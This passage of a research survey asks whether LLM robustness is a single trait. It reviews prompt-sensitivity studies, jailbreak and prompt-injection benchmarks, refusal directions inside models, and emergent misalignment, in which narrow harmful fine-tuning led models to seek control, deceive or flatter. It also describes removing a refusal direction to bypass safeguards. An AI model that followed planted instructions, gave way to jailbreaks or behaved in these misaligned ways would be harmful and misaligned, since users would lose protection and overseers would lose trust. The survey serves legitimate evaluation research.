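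The strict definition of consistency magnifies such gaps. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of differing from the model's usual one, 79% of questions would count as consistent. With a 2.4% chance, only 56% would. A softer measure would show a much smaller difference. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses one, the share of versions that receive the most common answer.

Some inconsistency would occur even if the prompt stayed the same, since both temperatures allow some randomness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that all four models it tested behaved inconsistently on identical inputs.

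### Evidence from tables

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also draw on an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, introduced in *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025). It tested 14 models on ten datasets and presented each table in 35 ways, for example as HTML or with the rows shuffled. A model's robustness score is 1 minus the average gap between its best and worst scores on the same question.

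The later paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness on ToRR, which it describes as "at the dataset level". But the 14 models' overall averages also correlate at 0.91, so the figure was probably calculated across models rather than across datasets. If so, it shows that models that are better with tables also tend to be more robust, but it is little evidence of whether robustness depends more on the task than on the model.

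The later paper lists every score for two datasets, and the relationship between performance and robustness is very different on each. On WikiTQ, which asks fairly easy questions about Wikipedia tables, the two correlate at 0.98. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, they correlate at −0.11. The difference comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness, 0.63. A model that fails in nearly every format can't vary much between formats. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the FinQA correlation is 0.61.

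The same scores allow a rough test of whether robustness carries over between tasks. The models' robustness on WikiTQ correlates with their robustness on FinQA at 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.72), so there could be no general tendency or a fairly strong one.

### Models that are consistently wrong

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave all the versions to 34 models. On average, models gave the same answer to every version of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

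Accuracy and consistency correlated at 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, and at −0.51 among smaller models. Six of the smaller models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if each always picked the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent under any rewording, so these six could account for much of the negative correlation.

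Consistent errors also occur in models that score above chance. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on every dataset, 0.85 to 0.89, but the lowest accuracy, 33% to 44%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.77 to 0.81, but was usually the most accurate.

Greater ability does not always bring greater stability either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an older finding that the larger Llama 2 model scored higher on average but varied slightly more between prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 10 points on an easy set of science questions, more than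 on the harder set. If stability came from mastery alone, the drop should have been smaller on the easy set, but the study tested only two models.

### Separating brittleness from difficulty

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) developed *Brittlebench* to separate a model's sensitivity to prompts from the difficulty of the questions. They applied 15 kinds of harmless change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded whether each answer was right (Y = 1) or wrong (Y = 0). The variance of Y then has two parts:

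Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions in how often the model is right. V_prompt is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. If the model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance for that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model gets every version right or every version wrong. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y), after summing each variance over the benchmarks.

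The score was about one half for most of the six open models and above one quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These scores are upper limits on the effect of the changes. The researchers ran each version only once, so random variation in the answers also counts as brittleness.

The brittleness score also still depends partly on accuracy. Suppose one model always gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, and gets the other 20% right in half of their versions. V_prompt is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and Var(Y) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its score is 0.05 / 0.21, or 24%. A stronger model always gets 90% right and gets the other 10% right in half of their versions. It has half as many unstable questions, but its score is 0.025 / 0.0475, or 53%. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, it makes few stable errors, so even a little instability can account for most of the variance.

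Changes in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows each model's largest drop in accuracy from any single change to the prompt in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos and missing words. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks to both ends of the prompt, and added context includes a persona or an emotional appeal.

| Model | Word-level changes (points lost) | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
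|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The correlation between original accuracy and the average loss over the four groups is −0.85 across all the models, but −0.30 without Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. The apparent support for the view that consistency follows ability therefore depends heavily on that one model.

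Some of that model's losses may reflect misplaced answers rather than failures of understanding. When the prompts included worked examples, padding them with quotation marks reduced its accuracy to 11%, well below what guessing would give on most of these benchmarks. The model probably often failed to put its answer in the tag that the scoring program read. A change that disrupts the answer format can therefore be mistaken for one that confuses the model. Format also affected the safety scores discussed earlier.

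What goes wrong also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced the accuracy of Qwen 3 32B from 37% to 1%, because models copied the misspellings into their code and it no longer ran. On GSM8K, padding lowered the same model's score by 45 points but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 5. Added context lowered Qwen's score by 11 points and raised Llama's by 12.

Reasoning before answering did little to prevent these losses. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy, but the average loss from the three most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

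In *Brittlebench*, a single change reordered the six open models in 63% of cases. But Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected rankings, with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, above 0.9 on every benchmark. The two results are compatible because their models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so small changes could seldom reorder them, and because paraphrases were among the milder changes in *Brittlebench*.

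### Does resisting one change predict resisting another?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe different types of change as largely equivalent sources of noise, because each had very little effect on average accuracy. But an average can stay the same while some models gain and others lose. We have to compare how much accuracy each model loses under each type of change to find out whether the same models resist them all.

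The table from *Brittlebench* gives six such comparisons. Losses from padding and added context correlate at 0.62. Losses from word-level changes correlate with losses from paraphrase at 0.45, added context at 0.42 and padding at 0.37. Losses from paraphrase correlate with losses from added context at −0.07 and padding at −0.53. The six correlations average 0.21.

With only eight models, even the highest correlation has a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.92. That correlation falls to −0.19 without Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5's results were uneven, with the smallest loss of any model from padding and the largest from paraphrase. It ran with minimal reasoning, so this pattern may differ at its usual settings.

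In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 smaller models from four developers. They altered up to half of the words in each question by adding typos or by doubling or removing letters. In other versions, they kept the question and the right answer the same but replaced a wrong option with a phrase such as "All of the above" or "Both A and B". They concluded that vulnerability depends on both the model and the dataset, and found no clear link between model size and robustness.

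Their published MMLU scores let us correlate the models' losses in percentage points. For typos and missing letters, the table uses the versions with half the words altered.

| | Typos | Missing letters | "All of the above" | "Both A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1 | | | |
| Missing letters | 0.95 | 1 | | |
| "All of the above" | −0.28 | −0.41 | 1 | |
| "Both A and B" | −0.32 | −0.51 | 0.85 | 1 |

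Models that lose a lot of accuracy to typos also lose a lot to missing letters, and losses from the two changes to the answer options are also correlated. But losses from misspelling do not rise with losses from new options, so the models seem to have two narrow vulnerabilities rather than one general one. The vulnerability to new options may be a preference for certain phrases. Llama 3.2 1B scored 6% when "All of the above" was an option, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have chosen that option very often.

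Losses in percentage points can mislead, however, because an accurate model has more to lose. We can instead divide each loss by the model's original margin over guessing. Typos and "All of the above" then correlate at 0.38. This could reflect a weak general tendency, but accuracy alone could also produce it, because weaker models lose a larger share of their margin to both changes. With original accuracy held constant, the partial correlation is 0.04, compared with 0.92 for typos and missing letters. Twelve models are still too few to rule out a moderate link between typos and "All of the above".

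Even though the results for typos and missing letters agree closely, the two may affect models differently. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that two changes can do similar damage to a model's output while disrupting different parts of the network.

Resistance to one type of change may not carry over between tasks either. In *LANTERN*, the models' losses from typos on MMLU have a correlation of 0.01 with their losses from typos on MuSR, the test of reasoning about long stories. Noise may explain some of this, since three of the 12 models did as well or better on MuSR with typos. The correlation between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is higher, at 0.78, but it falls to 0.26 without Phi-3.5-mini, which was unusually sensitive to typos on both.

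The MMLU-Pro comparison leaves out two small Gemma models because their original scores look faulty. Kodavali and Singh count these models among the most robust, partly because they scored higher with typos than without. One rose from 7% to 22%. But MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing should give about 10%. The rise is therefore more likely to come from a fault in the original test than from a benefit of typos.

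*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that the damage from typos depends on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the accuracy of Qwen models barely changed on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, but typos did more harm on reasoning tasks. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle badly typed requests therefore needs to test it on the task it will perform.

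## Resistance to jailbreaks and injected instructions

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, unlike typos and odd formatting, which are usually accidental. Models that resist one kind of jailbreak tend to resist others, but there is much less evidence that they also ignore instructions planted in the material they read.

### Different kinds of jailbreak

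In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Three of the tests, called Jailbroken, Cipher and PAIR, use different kinds of jailbreak. Even within a single jailbreak test, a model's best and worst categories were 47 points apart on average. The researchers concluded that resisting one style of jailbreak offers "almost no guarantee" of resisting another.

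Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so a large gap between a model's scores on two attacks does not show whether the same models do best against both. GPT-4o resisted 84% of the Jailbroken attacks and 5% of the PAIR attacks, while Llama 3.3 70B resisted 79% and 2%. Each model has a gap of almost 80 points, but GPT-4o resisted more of both attacks than Llama did.

Across the 20 highest-rated models, the rank correlation between published scores is 0.93 for Jailbroken and PAIR, 0.73 for Cipher and PAIR, and 0.68 for Jailbroken and Cipher. Five of the 20 are versions of Qwen3.5 that resisted at least 97% of the attacks on every test. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.90, 0.59 and 0.57. Models that resist one of these kinds of jailbreak therefore usually resist the others.

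This agreement may partly reflect the tests' shared method or how readily the models refuse requests, rather than robustness. The three tests appear to use harmful requests from the same collection, AdvBench, and the same model judges the answers. Models that resisted more jailbreaks also tended to refuse more harmless requests (jailbreak and over-refusal scores correlated at −0.39 across all the models). BenchMIRT's safety dimension has the same ambiguity.

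Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested three kinds of jailbreak on nine small open models, with ten attempts per request. On HarmBench requests, the pairwise rank correlations between the attacks' success rates across models were 0.71, 0.89 and 0.92. These correlations depend partly on extreme cases, since one model had received no safety training and every attack succeeded against it.

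The clearest exception is Qwen3 4B. The GCG attack succeeded on only 36% of requests, the second-lowest rate of the nine, but the PAIR attack succeeded on 98%. A version of the same model with extra safety training did worse against GCG (67%) and better against PAIR (75%).

Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated their evaluation on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. For each attack, the two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. However, both benchmarks used the same attacks and the same judge, and the researchers acknowledge that JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench. The correlations are therefore closer to a measure of one test's reliability than to evidence of convergent validity between two tests. They also cannot show that resistance carries over to a different kind of attack.

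The same study measured how much computation an attacker needs before half of the requests succeed. This measure can distinguish a model that complies immediately from one that complies on the tenth attempt, which an ordinary success rate cannot. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG but less than threefold for the attack that needed the least.

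Much of the 20-fold rise comes from the model's size. GCG has to run the target model many times, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Total compute is a sensible measure of the resources an attacker would need, but in a factor analysis it would make larger models look more robust just because they take more compute to run.

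*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared five families of attack on seven small open models. Mistral 7B was the most vulnerable to all five, which is consistent with a general weakness. The ranking of the other six models depended on the attack. Success rates for the two most effective families, hypothetical framing and obfuscation, had a rank correlation of only 0.11 across models.

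That low figure is weak evidence that the two vulnerabilities are separate. Obfuscation attacks succeeded between 56% and 64% of the time on every model except Mistral. Each rate comes from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too imprecise to rank those six models reliably. Niloy and Rahaman also call their results provisional because they have not checked their judge model against human labels. When they replaced the judge with keyword matching, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second least vulnerable model to the most vulnerable. The keyword list had missed at least 49 of Llama's refusals because they contained curly apostrophes.

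### Prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to follow planted instructions. The participants did not know which model they were attacking. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

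The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. If resistance to injection is a single trait, attacks and models should fit on one scale, much like questions and test-takers in item response theory. An attack that works against a very resistant model should also work against less resistant ones.

The results largely follow this pattern. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence of a common resistance to injection, although only 44 of the attacks were ones that had beaten Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike.

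Some results do not fit a single scale of robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition, but more of the repeated attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova Premier. Most models were most vulnerable when calling software tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were more vulnerable when operating a computer. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it called tools.

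The success rate also combines two behaviours. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attacks met the other conditions, which gives an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 24% of the attacks that led to the harmful action met the other conditions. A model could therefore score well by ignoring planted instructions or by telling the user what it had done. Both behaviours protect the user, but they may depend on different traits.

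Models with greater general capability were only slightly more resistant. Across 13 models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, correlated at −0.31 with attack success (p = 0.3). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship or none.

Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The three Claude models had rates of 1.3% or less. An injection factor in a sample like this could therefore reflect the mix of models, with a few developers' training methods producing the differences.

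### Do models that refuse harmful tasks also resist injections?

*Safety, or Just Capability?* addresses this question most directly. It tests whether four benchmarks of agent safety can replace one another when a developer chooses a model. The researchers ran each benchmark on up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers.

AgentHarm tests whether a model with tools will carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether a model follows instructions planted in the results its tools return. R-Judge tests how well a model classifies records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Eighteen models had usable scores on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. The table shows five of them, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

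| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (safe records recognised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge, while GPT-4.1 nano ranks first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. The rank correlation is 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. When the researchers split each test's questions in half, the two halves gave nearly the same ranking, so chance in which questions each test includes cannot explain why the tests disagree.

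The scoring rules may explain some of it. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. InjecAgent leaves out answers its scoring program cannot read. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.32 is based on only 116 of its 300 answers because the rest were unreadable. The score would be 0.12 if all the unreadable answers counted as successful attacks and 0.74 if they all counted as safe. Incompetence therefore raises scores on AgentHarm but has no consistent effect on InjecAgent. This difference could hide a real link between refusing harmful tasks and resisting injections.

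The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, mentioned earlier, was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18. The smaller sample seemed to show a trade-off, with models that were better at recognising safe behaviour more willing to do harm. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation in the larger sample is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time is left out.

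They also looked for a common factor in the three safety scores and two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA. The first principal component of the rankings had an eigenvalue of about 2.04. Random data exceed 2.18 in 5% of cases, so parallel analysis kept no factor. Using the scores instead of rankings gave an eigenvalue of about 2.44, which would pass that threshold. But AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction from the other four tests, so this component would not be a general factor. With only eighteen models, parallel analysis could miss a real factor.

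### A benchmark that rewards constant suspicion

R-Judge's official score can be high for a model that makes no distinctions at all. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

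The scoring formula also determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. F1 correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, whereas the share of safe records that models recognised correlated at only 0.16. That share has the opposite flaw to F1, because a program that always answered "safe" would get full marks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.52 because it called almost every record unsafe.

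### What the agent tests predict

*Safety, or Just Capability?* also compared the agent benchmarks with three other tests: one used jailbreaks in ordinary conversation, one put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and one measured success on ordinary customer-service tasks. The table gives rank correlations after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores.

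| Agent benchmark | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.72 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
| InjecAgent | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| R-Judge (safe records recognised) | −0.11 | 0.37 | −0.09 |

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is the only one clearly different from zero. It is better evidence of convergent validity than the match between HarmBench and JailbreakBench, because AgentHarm scores actions taken with tools, while the jailbreak test scores written answers. Both tests used judges from OpenAI, but replacing AgentHarm's judge with a Gemini model lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

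However, the estimate is imprecise. It is based on 19 models from eight developers, and resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would fall to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a general tendency to refuse could explain the correlation. The researchers checked for this with XSTest's harmless requests and found almost no correlation between AgentHarm scores and over-refusal (−0.01 among 17 models). This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because over-refusal varied little among the models. Only two refused more than 15% of the harmless requests.

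The correlation between InjecAgent and jailbreak resistance is the most important figure in the table for judging whether a general robustness trait exists. It is 0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.67, again calculated by resampling developers. A strong general resistance to attack should have produced a higher correlation, but a moderate link is still consistent with the data.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* extends the 12-model comparison by Li and colleagues, which used AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and a fourth benchmark. Kendall's W, which measures how well the benchmarks' rankings agree, was only 0.10 in that comparison. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. This is surprising because InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection and should agree. But W combines all four benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether those two did.

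The comparison of those two benchmarks planned for *Safety, or Just Capability?* had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few for a useful estimate. Injection tests may therefore disagree with jailbreak tests partly because injection tests also disagree with one another.

### Attacks and unusual text

Deniz and colleagues also scored two kinds of robustness that have little to do with refusal. The adversarial tests, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, measure accuracy on language questions with wording altered to mislead a model. In the out-of-distribution test, a model judges whether a passage rewritten in an unusual style, such as Shakespeare's, is positive or negative. The gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 36 points on the adversarial tests and 14 on the out-of-distribution test, compared with 47 for jailbreaks.

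Across all the models, the adversarial and out-of-distribution scores correlated at 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83). We added jailbreaks to the comparison for 42 of the models, using published scores. Seven of the 42 are distilled models, which learned by imitating another model's answers. Two of these had extremely low scores on both kinds of altered text, so the table also gives the correlations without the seven distilled models.

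| Pair of scores | All 42 models | Without distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and out-of-distribution | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial and jailbreak | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Out-of-distribution and jailbreak | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Models that handle misleading wording well also handle unusual styles well, but neither score predicts jailbreak resistance well. For the 35 models in the last column, the confidence interval for the correlation between adversarial and jailbreak scores is about −0.03 to 0.58, and it would be wider if we accounted for some models being related.

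General capability could raise scores on both kinds of altered text, as Ren and colleagues' results for AdvGLUE suggest, so the high correlation between the scores does not show a shared robustness trait. Both scores measure a model's accuracy on the altered text, not how much accuracy it loses, and both include judging whether a text is positive.

Deniz and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring several kinds of robustness on a large set of models, but it does not use several methods for each kind. It scores altered text by accuracy and jailbreaks with a judge model, so a weak correlation between the two could reflect either different traits or different scoring methods. It also doesn't test prompt injection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tests both jailbreaks and injections, but it also scores them differently and includes only about 20 models.

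A full multitrait-multimethod study would test jailbreaks, injections and rewording on the same models, each in at least two formats with different scorers. It would also need about 85 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Even Desai and colleagues' sample covered only 31 model families.

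## Whether changing one kind of robustness changes the others

Training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks may or may not make it better at ignoring instructions planted in emails. To find out, researchers would have to train a model to resist jailbreaks and test how well it ignores planted instructions before and after. Correlations across models cannot answer this question, because they only show whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

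### Differences between models and mechanisms inside one

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden made a similar point about human intelligence in 2003. They imagine Albert Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules in working memory, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence describes how Einstein differs from other people and is not one of these steps. A factor analysis of many people's scores does not show that anything inside Einstein corresponds to general intelligence.

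They also cite simulations in which each imaginary person's scores varied over time in a different way, with one factor for one person, two for another, and so on. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors still fitted very well.

Weinberger argues that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within individual people. In a response, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) accepts that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are.

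Real people show the same gap between the two kinds of structure. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 young adults nine tests of memory and mental speed on about 100 different days to see whether a person who did unusually well on one test on a given day also did unusually well on the others. The general factor was much weaker in these daily ups and downs than in comparisons between people. Mental speed loaded 0.27 on the general factor between people but −0.06 within them, once the researchers had removed gradual improvement from practice. The two kinds of memory still rose and fell together. For almost all the tests, predicting someone's good and bad days from correlations between people was no more accurate than assuming that person's average.

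*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* suggests that such differences can arise when two kinds of performance depend on the same resource. Suppose one AI developer has 1,000 hours for safety training and another has 100. The first developer's model will probably score higher on resisting both jailbreaks and injections, so the scores will correlate across models. But each developer has to divide its hours between the two, so improving one score may mean neglecting the other.

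### Training image classifiers against one threat

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, ran this kind of experiment on image classifiers. They trained several copies of a small neural network to recognise types of animal. One copy had ordinary training. Another also learned from pictures with ten common disturbances, such as blur, noise and rotation. Four more learned from adversarial images, which have small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes.

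Laugros and colleagues defined robustness as accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. Training on common disturbances raised average robustness to them from 0.85 to 0.97 but gave no protection against attacks. Against one standard attack, the model trained this way and the ordinary model both scored 0.02. Training on attacks raised that score to between 0.41 and 0.62 but left average robustness to common disturbances at about 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

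Their detailed results are less tidy. The table gives the scores for some of the disturbances, with the four attack-trained copies averaged together.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Change of brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted picture | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

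Training on attacks made models more robust to noise and blur but less robust to changes in contrast, brightness and position, and these effects cancelled out on average. The gain on noise fits earlier research, cited by Laugros and colleagues, that found mathematical links between adversarial changes and random noise. Robustness to attacks and robustness to common disturbances can therefore fairly be called "independent" on average, but not for each disturbance taken separately.

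Robustness carried over best between similar threats. A network trained on one type of noise scored at least 0.96 on two other types, and training on one attack helped against the other three. But training on blur did not help with noise. Similarly, in language models, the performance drop from typos predicted the drop from missing letters but not the drop from new answer options.

In jailbreak tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training resisted one attack better than the original and another worse. If robustness were a general trait, we would expect better resistance to both. The result suggests that robustness may transfer unevenly, but a single pair of models cannot establish a pattern.

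A full test would start with identical copies of one language model. Researchers would train each copy against a different threat, and train a control copy on the same amount of harmless text. They would then test every copy against every threat. They would also test each copy for over-refusal and on ordinary tasks, to check that jailbreak training had not simply taught it to refuse anything suspicious.

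### Refusal inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across these numbers, and researchers can strengthen or remove it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models and found one direction in each model that governed refusal. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

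This direction behaves much like refusal strictness, the statistical factor found in comparisons across models, but that does not show that the two are the same. Arditi and colleagues found the direction in every model they tested, and models could differ in strictness for other reasons, such as how easily a request activates the direction.

If refusal were part of a broader safety trait, removing the refusal direction should also damage other safe behaviour. It does lower scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but has little effect on most other benchmarks. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) developed a more precise way of finding refusal directions. Across seven models, the average loss on TruthfulQA was 3.1 points with their method, compared with 5.6 with the older one. Almost half of the apparent link between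 refusal and truthfulness therefore came from the older method's imprecision.

Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the idea that refusal has only one direction, finding several that could each control it. Directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers of the model mix them together, so the researchers looked for directions that stayed unaffected when they intervened on the others. They found more than one and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

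Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They studied 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as potential harm, missing information, or the need for an ability the model lacks. Each set had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the 11 made the model refuse more of everything, and the effects differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One direction produced warnings about danger, for example, and another produced reminders that the model is not human.

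Part of this similarity comes from how strongly the researchers steered the models. At the strengths they report for Gemma 2 9B, the model refused at least 92% of both the requests it should refuse and the harmless ones, whichever direction they used, which left little room for the directions to differ. Removing directions was more informative. Without the direction for harmful requests, models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests they should refuse for reasons other than safety. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 sets together suppressed most refusals of every kind. Refusal therefore seems to have both a shared component and more specialised ones, at least in the three small models that Joad and colleagues tested.

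Recognising harm may be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing even though its activations still marked the request as harmful. This supports the distinction between judgement and strictness that signal detection theory draws from a model's responses alone. None of these experiments tests whether the same directions help a model ignore planted instructions or cope with rewording.

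### Bad training that spreads

The clearest evidence that one change can alter many behaviours comes from training models to do something harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in 2025 in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports misaligned answer rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

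When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone does not explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that bad training in four unrelated areas involved the same small set of directions inside the model, which existed before the training began. Blocking these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These interventions are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation would be.

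But the resulting misbehaviour varies. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the same subject as the training and checked whether models had simply become less capable. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely on individual behaviours. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Earlier work they cite found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to give directly harmful recommendations.

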